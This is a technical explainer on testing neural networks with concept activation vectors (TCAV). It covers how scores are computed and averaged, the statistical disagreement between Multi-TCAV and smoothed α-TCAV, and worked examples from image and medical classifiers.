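# Testing a neural network's sensitivity to several concepts at once

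## How one concept is tested, and what can be averaged

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) tests whether a neural network's output for some class of inputs responds to a concept that a person has chosen. The standard example is whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". The classifier's inputs are pixel values and its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, none of them labelled "stripes". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on a trained network without retraining, and the concept need not be among the labels of the training data.

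An analyst who tests a network's sensitivity to stripes will usually test dots and zigzags too, in several layers and for several classes, and soon has hundreds of scores. To interpret a comparison, average or combination of these scores, we need to know what a single score measures.

### From photographs to a concept vector

A neural network processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. We can therefore split the network at any layer into two functions. The first, f, takes an image x to the activations f(x) at that layer. The second, h, takes those activations to the network's raw score, or logit, for the class "zebra". If the layer has m units, f(x) is a point in an m-dimensional space, the activation space. In image networks, m can be large. For example, a layer that outputs a 14 × 14 grid with 512 numbers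 in each cell has 100,352 activations when the grid is flattened into a list.

The analyst defines the concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped things. Many studies take them from Broden, an annotated image collection that has about 50 examples for a typical concept, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The test also needs reference examples that stand for no concept in particular. These are usually drawn at random from the network's training images, which are plentiful and easy to obtain.

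The analyst runs both sets of images through the network up to the chosen layer, which gives two clouds of points in activation space, and then trains a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart. The classifier has a list of weights w and an offset b. Training adjusts them so that, as far as possible, w · a + b is positive for the activations a of striped images and negative for those of reference images. The points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary (a line if the layer had two units, a plane if it had three). The vector w is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept vector, or CAV, for "striped" at that layer.

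The concept vector depends on the striped images, the reference images and the layer. No zebra images have been needed so far, so the same vector can be used to test zebras, tigers or fire engines.

The classifier can be built in several ways. The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, others use logistic regression, and the simplest method subtracts the mean activations of the reference images from those of the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau found the resulting vectors very similar. The choice of reference images probably deserves more attention, because a concept vector always contrasts the concept with something else. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for clinical signs in a network that detects melanoma. With random images as the reference, the classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate, hardly better than guessing.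 With images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%. The two kinds of vector also differ in meaning, because the first contrasts the sign with everything else and the second contrasts it with its absence.

### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Zebras now come in. Take one zebra photograph x and imagine moving its activations a tiny distance ε along the concept vector v. The sensitivity of the zebra output to stripes, for this photograph, is the rate at which the logit changes:

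S(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h, lists for each unit the rate at which the logit changes as that unit's activation rises. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. The movement along v is an infinitesimal change in the activations inside the network, and the photograph itself stays the same.

The TCAV score summarises a whole class. It is the fraction of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

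TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

A score near 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra image, and a score near 0 means it raises the logit for almost none. Wenkmann and Garreau read a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. A score of 0.8 means the step raises the logit for 80% of the zebra images, not that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

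A small example shows what information the score keeps and loses. Suppose the layer has only two units. The concept vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the one for "dotted" is (0.8, −0.6). Five invented zebra images have the gradients below. For the first image, the sensitivity to stripes is 1.28 × 0.6 + 1.54 × 0.8 = 2.0.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to dots |
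|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.28, 1.54) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1.06, 1.08) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.68, 0.74) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.38, 0.34) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | (−1.90, 0.80) | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean sensitivity | | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Stripes and dots get the same score because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their magnitude. Stripes have a sizeable positive effect on most of the images, while dots have almost no effect on four of them and a large negative effect on the fifth, so the mean sensitivities have opposite signs. Small changes in the sensitivities can also change the score a lot. If a new draw of reference examples tilted the dots vector just enough to lower each sensitivity in the last column by 0.15, three of the five signs would flip and the score would drop from 0.8 to 0.2, while the mean sensitivity would go from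 −0.3 to −0.45.

The same thing happens with real images. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, tests the concept of stripes on 50 zebra photographs with two different sets of random reference images. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, both sets give the maximum score of 1.0, but the magnitude is 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. In an earlier layer, the set with the lower score (0.98 against 1.0) has the larger magnitude (1.97 against 1.75). The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path of inputs, so its values are not exactly what the formula above would give.

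Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. Counting signs has the practical advantage that the score does not depend on the length of the concept vector, since doubling the length doubles every sensitivity but changes no sign. However, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, and a concept with no effect on any input would get a score of 0, which looks like strong opposition.

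### Whether a concept is encoded, and whether it is used

The procedure yields two numbers that are easy to confuse, the classifier's accuracy and the TCAV score. Schnoor and colleagues relate accuracy to whether the layer encodes the concept, and the TCAV score, which measures sensitivity, to whether the network uses the concept for its prediction. If the classifier can tell new striped images from new reference images, the layer's activations must contain something that goes along with stripes.

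Kim and colleagues measured the classifiers' accuracy at each layer on images held out from training. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and it rose in the later layers for objects and people. High accuracy does not show that the rest of the network uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a paper on networks that process sentences, reports controlled synthetic tests in which a classifier could extract a property with high accuracy even though the network's task did not require it.

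Later experiments have shown that a network can encode information without using it, and can use information that a linear classifier reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count squares and rectangles, then copied activations from one image's processing into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activations could change the answer from one to two. These results come from one network and 20 pairs of images, so they show that such mismatches can occur, but not how often.

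*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar split in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study broke a classifier for true and false statements into smaller features, then ranked them by how closely they matched the classifier's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour responded to them according to its gradient. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on the first list and 1% for random ones. The second ranking is based on gradients, as TCAV's sensitivity is, so the result gives some support for testing sensitivity as well as the classifier's accuracy.

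Kim and colleagues found more direct support in a test where they knew roughly the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To learn whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks kept their accuracy and the picture concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

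A low sensitivity is still hard to interpret, because the concept vector comes from a classifier trained only to separate examples, and the network may use a different direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how large the difference can be. They fitted linear predictors of people's birth years to the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model, using both ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares fitted the years more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.067 against 0.251. They then took the activations for one person and replaced their component along the fitted direction with another person's, which should shift the model's prediction towards the other person's decade. Replacement along the least-squares direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as with no replacement, while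 replacement along the ridge direction reduced it to 7.1.

Their explanation starts from the weight that regression puts on each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. With no penalty, the denominator is close to zero where the activations hardly vary, so a tiny accidental covariance produces a very large weight. A positive λ keeps the denominator away from zero. The experiment does not carry over directly to TCAV, because it used a numerical target rather than a yes-or-no concept and measured fit on the same 8,000 prompts it used for training. TCAV's standard logistic regression also includes a penalty. But the experiment does mean that a sensitivity near zero may arise either because the network does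 not use stripes or because the classifier found a direction that separates striped images well but that the network does not use.

### Five things to average over

A TCAV score is computed for one concept vector, one layer and one class. An analysis can vary five things, and people report averages over most of them, often calling these averages "scores" too.

| The average runs over | What stays fixed | What the average means |
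|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Concept vector, layer, class | Averaging signs (1 for positive, 0 otherwise) gives the TCAV score; averaging the sensitivities gives a mean strength |
| Runs | Concept, layer, class | The score to expect from a typical draw of examples |
| Layers | Concept, class | A summary of tests made with different vectors in different activation spaces |
| Classes | Concept, layer | How often the concept pushes inputs towards their own class, whichever class that is |
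| Concepts | Layer, class | The typical score in a list of concepts, which depends on who wrote the list |

A run trains a concept vector on one draw of examples and computes a TCAV score from it. Scores vary between runs because each new draw gives a slightly different boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get 0.7 from one run and 0.5 from the next. Because of this variation, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times. The average score over s runs is (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₛ)/s, where Tᵢ is the score from run i. Schnoor and colleagues call this average Multi-TCAV, and Wenkmann and Garreau call it the multi-run TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and draw only new reference examples for each run, while Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random.

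The "Multi" in Multi-TCAV refers to several vectors for one concept, not several concepts. Training ten vectors for "striped" and averaging their scores gives a more reliable result for stripes, but no information about other concepts. Combining "striped" with "dotted" and "zigzagged" is a different operation, whether the aim is a joint score (one number for the influence of the whole set) or an estimate of what dots add once stripes are accounted for. Averaging the scores of separate concepts gives neither. If stripes score 0.9 and dots 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as for two concepts that have no consistent effect.

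Effects can cancel in the same way when they are averaged over classes. A concept that raises the network's score for zebras and lowers its score for leopards may appear to have no effect on average, although both effects are real and the contrast between them may be the most useful finding.

Averaging over layers needs more care, because each layer has its own activation space and its own concept vector. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores over the layers of GoogLeNet for the zebra class. Stripes averaged 0.783, with a standard deviation of 0.185 between layers, and dots averaged 0.463, with a standard deviation of 0.218. The averages rank the two concepts as one would expect, but they hide the fact that in one layer every concept tested, including dots, had a high score. The paper proposes fusing the vectors from all layers into a single representation, after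 which the standard deviation for dots falls to 0.019. The training procedure penalises differences in score between layers, so this small spread is weak evidence that the layers agree.

Nicolson and colleagues give reasons to think that a concept's vectors from different layers often do not represent the same thing. In one of their networks, trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when tested in one layer and a negative influence when tested in the next, even though the classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer. Outright contradiction was uncommon, but in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 14% of the combinations of concept and class tested had at least a quarter of their significant layer scores pointing in the opposite direction to the majority. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors from different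 layers capture different components of a concept. If so, an average over layers combines measurements of slightly different things, and it makes sense to report the separate scores next to it.

### Four statistical terms

Even a concept vector trained on meaningless examples gives some TCAV score, so analysts usually use a significance test to tell a real effect from chance. The test may reject a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no effect. Kim and colleagues apply a t-test to the scores from repeated runs, with the null hypothesis that the TCAV score equals 0.5. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

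Testing ten concepts at eight layers for twenty classes takes 1,600 tests. These form a family of tests when we interpret their results together. If no concept had any effect anywhere, a significance threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 80 false positives on average.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate, a less strict criterion, is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. An analyst who keeps it at 10% and declares 200 of the 1,600 results significant should expect about 20 of them to be false positives.

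## Averaging several vectors for one concept, or smoothing one vector's score

A comparison between stripes and dots means little if a new draw of examples would noticeably change either score. Researchers disagree about how to get a stable score for a single concept. In the 2026 version of their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend training many concept vectors on modest samples and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one vector on all the available examples and replacing the count of positive signs with a smoother measure.

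### How Multi-TCAV divides the examples

Suppose an analyst has 200 photographs of striped things and 200 reference photographs, so N = 400 examples. In Schnoor and colleagues' version of Multi-TCAV, the analyst divides them into s batches that share no photographs. With s = 5, each batch holds 40 striped and 40 reference photographs, or n = 80 examples. The analyst trains one concept vector on each batch, uses each vector to compute a TCAV score for the same zebra images, and averages the five scores.

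Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the reference examples, because concept examples are usually scarcer. Each of their five runs would use all 200 striped photographs and a different set of 40 reference photographs.

This choice determines which chance variation the average can remove. For vectors computed as a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance, which describes how the vector varies from one draw of examples to the next:

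covariance of the concept vector = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reference and concept examples, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations within each group. If each run uses 50 striped photographs and 500 reference photographs, with equal spread in both groups, the reference term is proportional to 1/500 and the concept term to 1/50, so about 91% of the variance comes from the striped photographs. Runs that reuse the same 50 striped photographs share the error from those photographs, so averaging the runs cannot reduce it. The analyst may get almost the same average every time, while a colleague who collected 50 other striped photographs gets a different one.

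An appendix by Wenkmann and Garreau suggests that this source of error is real. They varied the number of concept examples while keeping the reference procedure fixed, and larger concept sets generally gave more stable vectors and sensitivities for images, text, tables, and images paired with text.

### Why a stable vector can still give an unstable score

Wenkmann and Garreau measure a concept vector's variance as the sum of its entries' variances. For logistic regression with a fixed concept set, they prove that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N under some technical assumptions, where N is now the number of reference examples in a run. An input's gradient does not change between runs, so the variance of its sensitivity falls at the same rate.

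Experiments to check the theory increased the number of reference examples, N, from 10 to 300, with 50 vectors trained at each size and the whole procedure repeated ten times. The experiments covered image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, language models, and models that process images and text together. The vectors' variance fell roughly as 1/N in all of them. The variance of the TCAV score fell at first, but in many settings it then levelled off.

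They attribute the plateau to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, which they call borderline points. Suppose a fifth of the zebra images have a true sensitivity to dots of exactly zero. However precise the concept vector becomes, its remaining error will push each of these sensitivities slightly above or below zero, and the TCAV score depends only on the sign. Because all the images are tested with the same vector, their signs can flip together. If all of them did, the score would jump between, say, 0.5 and 0.7, and its variance would stay at 0.01. If they flipped independently in a class of 50 images, the variance would be only 0.001.

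A small but nonzero sensitivity eventually settles on one sign, but the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the sensitivity, so an effect half as large takes four times as many examples. For weak effects, the plateau may therefore continue well past the largest sample an analyst could collect.

How high the plateau is depends heavily on the network and on how the analyst computes the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance of the TCAV scores, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited reference examples. These are some of their fits:

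| Network and layer | Vectors from logistic regression | Vectors from difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), layer2 | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 0.0429/N + 0.00033 |
| ResNet-50 (images), layer3 | 0.0784/N + 0.00058 | 0.0548/N + 0.00015 |
| BERT (film reviews), encoder layer 2 | 0.295/N + 0.0065 | 0.16/N + 0.00027 |
| BERT (film reviews), encoder layer 4 | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.449/N + almost 0 |

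The square root of b gives the remaining variation on the same scale as the score. With logistic regression, it is about 0.04 in the first row, which would rarely change a conclusion, and 0.15 in the last row, which could easily turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5. With difference of means, it is much smaller in all four rows.

Borderline inputs may not be the whole explanation, because with logistic regression the fitted variance of the vectors themselves also had a floor. In layer2 of ResNet-50 this variance was 7.71/N + 0.0999, so at N = 300 the constant term was already about four times as large as the first. With difference of means, the floor was 0.0106 in the same layer and practically zero in the fourth encoder layer of BERT, where the floor under the TCAV score vanished too. The proof for logistic regression leaves out the optimisation procedure, which might account for some of the difference.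 A difference of means might also produce a direction with fewer sensitivities near zero. Even with difference of means, though, the floor was still 0.021 in one layer of the income network, a standard deviation of about 0.14.

Martin (2019), in the Cambridge master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already recommended this estimator, difference of means, as the best way to make TCAV scores less variable. He also considered applying a threshold to remove noise from the scores.

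### The case for many runs

If a single score keeps varying no matter how many reference examples it uses, an obvious remedy is to average several scores. The average of s independent scores has 1/s of the variance of one score. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this with a fixed total of 2,000 reference images. They divided the images among different numbers of runs, computed the average TCAV score for each division, and repeated the procedure to see how much the average varied. The average varied less with more runs, even though each run had fewer images.

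They therefore advise analysts who need the concept vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a network, to compute it as a difference of means from as many reference examples as possible. For ranking concepts by TCAV score, they recommend averaging many runs of modest size. Doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long in their experiments. They also warn that the right sample sizes have to be found again for each network, layer and implementation.

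The experiment with 2,000 images measured how much the average varied, but not how close it was to the right value. Low variance doesn't show that the average is accurate, because a procedure that always returned 0.5 would have no variance.

### What splitting does to the average

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed budget makes every vector noisier, and that noisier vectors pull the average towards 0.5. They show this with a simple model of one input. The input's true sensitivity is μ, and a concept vector trained on N examples gives an estimate that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where σ describes the noise contributed by a single example. The expected score for this input is the probability that the estimate is positive:

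expected score with one vector = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

If N = 400 and the effect is weak and positive (μ/σ = 0.05), then √400 × 0.05 = 1, and one vector trained on all the examples gets the sign right with probability 0.84. The score for one input is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13.

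If the examples are instead divided into five batches of 80, each batch gives √80 × 0.05 ≈ 0.45, and Φ(0.45) is about 0.67. The average of five such scores has the same mean, 0.67, and a variance of 0.67 × 0.33/5, or about 0.044. Splitting cuts the variance to a third but also moves the expected score about halfway from 0.84 to 0.5.

More runs of the same size would not undo this shift, only bring the average closer to 0.67. With the same network and concept, the expected score would be 0.59 for batches of 20 and 0.81 for batches of 320. So if stripes have 320 examples per run and dots have 20, dots will look more neutral even if the two effects are equally strong relative to the noise. Ranking concepts by their Multi-TCAV scores requires at least that the runs be the same size, and even then a concept whose examples vary more will score closer to 0.5.

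Whether the shift outweighs the gain in stability depends on the strength of the effect. The mean squared error combines the two, because it equals the variance plus the squared difference between the expected score and the correct score, which is 1 here because the true sensitivity is positive. In the example, the errors are nearly the same, at 0.16 for the single vector and 0.15 for Multi-TCAV. If the effect is twice as strong, the error is 0.023 for the single vector and 0.065 for Multi-TCAV, so splitting is clearly worse. Splitting is better for effects weaker than the one in the example.

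### Replacing the sign count with a smooth curve

α-TCAV, the alternative from Schnoor and colleagues, keeps the single vector and changes what each input contributes to the score. A zebra image with sensitivity S(x) contributes Φ(α · S(x)) instead of 1 or 0. This value rises gradually from 0 to 1 as S(x) increases, and it equals 0.5 when S(x) is zero. A larger α makes the rise steeper. A very large α brings back the sign count, and an α near zero gives every image about 0.5.

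Two values of α are special, and both are easiest to explain using the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated sensitivity and its true value. In the model, the standard error is σ/√N. Let t be the estimated sensitivity divided by its standard error.

With α = √N/σ, the image contributes Φ(t), the posterior probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate. This assumes a flat prior, which favours no value of the sensitivity over any other.

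With α = √N/(σ√(s − 1)), the image contributes Φ(t/√(s − 1)), and the expected score equals that of Multi-TCAV with s batches. For an image whose sensitivity is one standard error above zero, the sign count contributes 1, the posterior probability is 0.84, and the version that matches five batches contributes Φ(0.5), or 0.69.

The match works because we can treat each batch's vector as the pooled vector plus random noise, whose variance is s − 1 times that of the pooled vector. Given the pooled vector, the probability that a batch gives a positive sensitivity is therefore Φ(t/√(s − 1)). Multi-TCAV estimates this probability from five batches, so its estimate depends on the particular split, whereas the formula computes the probability directly. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the smoothed score for a whole class has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV and no larger variance. The proof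 assumes that the vectors are normally distributed with known covariance and that the pooled vector is the average of the batch vectors. Difference of means satisfies these conditions if the activations are normally distributed and the batches are equal in size. In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

Each image needs its own standard error, because the images have different gradients. The spread of sensitivities across the class is not a substitute, because it also includes real differences between images. For difference of means, the standard error follows from the covariance formula above. The analyst takes the dot product of the image's gradient with the activations of every concept example and every reference example, then calculates the variance of these products within each group. The analyst divides each variance by the number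 of examples in its group, adds the two results, and takes the square root to get the standard error. An image whose gradient is zero has no usable t, and Schnoor and colleagues give it a score of 0.5.

The five invented zebra images from the previous section had sensitivities to dots of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −2.0. Suppose each sensitivity has a standard error of 0.15, and a new draw of examples lowers all five by 0.15.

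| Score for dots | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Sign count (ordinary TCAV score) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Posterior probability | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Smoothed to match five batches | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The smoothed scores still vary, but far less. In the first draw, the score for stripes is about 0.80 under all three methods because its sensitivities are all more than three standard errors from zero. Smoothing therefore also gives the two concepts different scores, which were the same under the sign count.

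This separation would disappear with enough data. If the standard error for dots fell to 0.015, even a sensitivity of 0.1 would be more than six standard errors from zero, and the posterior version would return to 0.80. The score considers magnitude only relative to the estimate's uncertainty, so it measures how sure we can be of the sign, not how much the output changes. An analyst who wants the size of an effect still has to report the mean sensitivity.

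For the earlier example with N = 400 and μ/σ = 0.05, the formulas give the following values. The last column shows the variance for an input on which the concept has no effect.

| Score for one input | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error | Variance when μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, sign count | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Multi-TCAV, five batches | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One vector, smoothed to match Multi-TCAV | 0.67 | 0.027 | 0.13 | 0.032 |
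| One vector, posterior probability | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.083 |

In this example, the smoothed score that matches Multi-TCAV has about 40% less variance than Multi-TCAV, and the posterior probability has the smallest error of the four.

The values in the last column do not depend on N, because when the true sensitivity is zero, t follows a standard normal distribution at every sample size, and the posterior probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This smoothing lowers the plateau for neutral inputs to a third of its height but does not remove it. Keeping α fixed while N grows would remove it. The score for a neutral input would then settle at 0.5, and the score for any other input would settle at Φ(αμ), which depends on magnitude. But someone would have to choose α, and the score would change with the length of the concept vector, which does not affect the sign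 count or the two versions based on the standard error.

### The experiment with bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the four scores on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They trained a small nonlinear classifier three times, with different random seeds, on the activations of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They tested ten attributes on ten classes of birds, with total budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. For each combination they drew new examples 250 times and computed all four scores from the same draws, with difference-of-means vectors and five batches for Multi-TCAV. They chose the attributes by how many examples were available, before computing any results.

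The ordinary TCAV score from one vector varied most. The smoothed score that matches Multi-TCAV varied least, and its average stayed close to that of Multi-TCAV, as the theory predicts. The variance of all four methods fell as the budget grew, although generally more slowly than 1/N. The continued decrease for the ordinary score fits the low variance floors that Wenkmann and Garreau found for difference of means on images. A plateau may therefore be less of a concern with difference of means on an image network than with logistic regression on a language model.

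To check whether the scores were accurate as well as stable, Schnoor and colleagues computed a more precise reference direction for each attribute from separate photographs and recorded whether each test image had a positive sensitivity along it. They then calculated each method's Brier score, the average squared difference between its score for an image and the recorded result (1 for positive, 0 otherwise). A perfect method gets 0, and one that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25.

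The result depended on how they built the reference direction. The first direction was the difference between all the birds with the attribute and all the birds without it, and against this reference the posterior probability did best. But some attributes are much more common in some species than in others, so a direction meant to capture a hooked beak may partly capture whatever else distinguishes the species that have one. For the second direction, they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and then averaged over species. Against this reference, the more cautious score that matches Multi-TCAV was generally more reliable.

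On the second comparison, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly with a larger budget. Schnoor and colleagues explain that more examples bring the vector closer to the direction the method is estimating, which still mixes the attribute with species. As the random error shrinks, the difference between that direction and the one for the attribute alone becomes easier to see. A score can be stable and well calibrated for the wrong direction, and neither averaging nor smoothing would reveal this.

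The Brier scores leave out images whose sensitivity along the reference direction was within 2.576 standard errors of zero. This is reasonable because these images have no clear sign to compare with, but it means the calibration results provide little evidence about truly neutral inputs, which are the hardest case for all four methods.

Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The ranking from the posterior probability correlated almost perfectly with the ranking from ordinary TCAV scores, and the ranking from the other smoothed score correlated almost perfectly with the ranking from Multi-TCAV. An analyst who only wants to know which of several well-separated concepts scores highest can therefore probably skip smoothing. We can't tell from these correlations whether splitting the examples changes the ranking, because each one compares a smoothed score with the unsmoothed score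 it resembles.

### What would settle the dispute

The two groups disagree less than their opposite recommendations suggest. Both find that a concept vector's variance falls as 1/N, both blame the sign count for much of the remaining instability, and both would use all the examples for one vector if the vector itself were the goal. Wenkmann and Garreau also call for new versions of TCAV that build stability into the score, as α-TCAV attempts to do. The calculations of Schnoor and colleagues, in turn, confirm that an average of several sign counts varies less than a single one.

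They disagree about whether the pull towards 0.5 is acceptable, and they make different assumptions about what is scarce. With 50 concept examples and a million possible reference images, an analyst can add runs without shrinking the reference sets. Only computing time limits the number of runs, and each run can use all 50 concept examples with a large reference set. The objection to splitting is then much weaker, but the error from the 50 concept examples remains in every run. If the analyst instead divides the concept examples among five runs, each vector is based on only ten, and the objection applies in full.

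No published comparison covers both situations. Wenkmann and Garreau measured variance but did not compare the averages with a known answer. The bird experiment compared scores with a reference, but it used only one type of image network, one way of computing vectors and one number of batches, and its version of Multi-TCAV split the concept examples as well.

A better test would start with concepts that have thousands of examples. Researchers would set most of these aside to establish the true share of positive sensitivities in each class. They would then repeatedly draw a small sample, such as 50 concept examples and 2,000 reference examples, and apply five methods to it: the single sign count, the two smoothed scores, Multi-TCAV with only the reference examples split, and Multi-TCAV with both sets split. They would need to draw new concept examples each time, because otherwise the error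 from those examples would stay hidden. They would measure how far each method's score was from the true share and how often the method ranked two concepts correctly. The test should include linear support vector machines and a network for tabular data, because that combination produced the highest plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted, with variances of up to 0.098. If splitting only the reference examples came closest to the true shares, the advice to average many runs would hold for the usual case, where concept examples are scarce. If a smoothed score did as well or better, there would be little reason to train more than one vector.

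## Testing concepts separately and comparing their scores

The most common way to study several concepts is to score each one separately and compare the scores. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool, does this for concepts that an automatic method finds in images. For each concept, it trains 20 vectors and averages their scores (Multi-TCAV), and the user then compares the averages.

Testing concepts separately makes it easy to add new ones. The gradient of the zebra logit does not depend on the concept, so an analyst can compute it once for each image and layer and store it. Adding an eleventh concept then requires only some example pictures, a linear classifier for each run and a few dot products. The analyst does not have to retrain the network, and the ten existing scores do not change. In a regression of the output on several concepts, by contrast, adding dots can change the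 coefficient for stripes.

An analyst can also test concepts that the network's builders never labelled. Kim and colleagues give the example of an image network with an output for "doctor" but no input that stands for "man" or "woman". The analyst can collect pictures of women and pictures of people in scrubs, and test whether the "doctor" output responds more consistently to gender or to clothing.

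Each score is the share of zebra images whose logit rises with a small step towards the concept. For a fair comparison, the concepts should be tested with the same layer, class images, type of reference examples and size of run. Even then, the scores do not show whether two concepts affect the same images. If two concepts each score 0.6, the share of images on which both have a positive effect can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

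### What the 2018 charts showed

A 2018 ICML paper by Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison popular. Its bar charts cover all the layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3, both of which are image classifiers. Each chart shows the scores of a few concepts at each layer for one class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The concepts included colours, textures, objects, gender and race, and many of them, such as "red" and "striped", were not output classes. The charts leave out concept vectors that failed a significance test.

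Many of the results matched common sense, with red mattering for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested bias in the training data. The "female" concept scored high for aprons, and a race concept scored high for ping-pong balls, which agreed with earlier work by other researchers. The charts also suggested that concepts act at different depths in the network. The race concept's influence on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output, while the influence of stripes on "zebra" appeared in earlier layers.

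A first draft of the paper shows how an analyst can follow up a surprising score. Kim and colleagues used a cruder measure than the TCAV score. They added the whole concept vector to an image's activations and counted how often the probability of the class rose. "Baby" mattered for "school bus", and some of the school bus pictures showed young children in or in front of the bus. "Red" mattered for "cucumber", which they attributed to tomatoes and other red vegetables in the cucumber pictures. "Arms" mattered for "dumbbell", even though they had only 30 pictures of arms. Earlier researchers had found that an image generated to strongly activate the network's dumbbell output included an arm.

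These examples are a good argument for using TCAV to generate hypotheses, but weaker evidence that its scores are accurate. We already expect a network to use red to recognise fire engines, so a chart that shows this will seem convincing even if the method often gets less obvious cases wrong. The explanation for the cucumbers came after the score, and removing the tomatoes from the pictures would have been a more direct test.

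### Where the scores departed from doctors' criteria

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for particular signs, and different signs matter at different grades.

For level 4, the scores agreed with the doctors' criteria. They were high for signs typical of that level, such as scars from laser treatment, and low for a sign that does not indicate it. For level 1, the mild form, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) scored high, as a doctor would expect. But HMA, a category that covers haemorrhages and microaneurysms, also scored high, even though it is more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. A doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to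 give HMA less weight for level 1.

It is tempting to conclude that HMA causes these errors, but the score does not establish this. It shows that a step towards HMA raises the logit for level 1. If the network picks the level with the highest logit, the error depends on the difference between two logits:

sensitivity of the choice = sensitivity of the level 2 logit − sensitivity of the level 1 logit

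Suppose a step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit at a rate of 0.5 and the level 2 logit at a rate of 2. The step then pushes the network towards the error. If the rates are swapped, the step pushes the network away from the error. HMA could have a TCAV score of 1.0 for level 1 in both cases.

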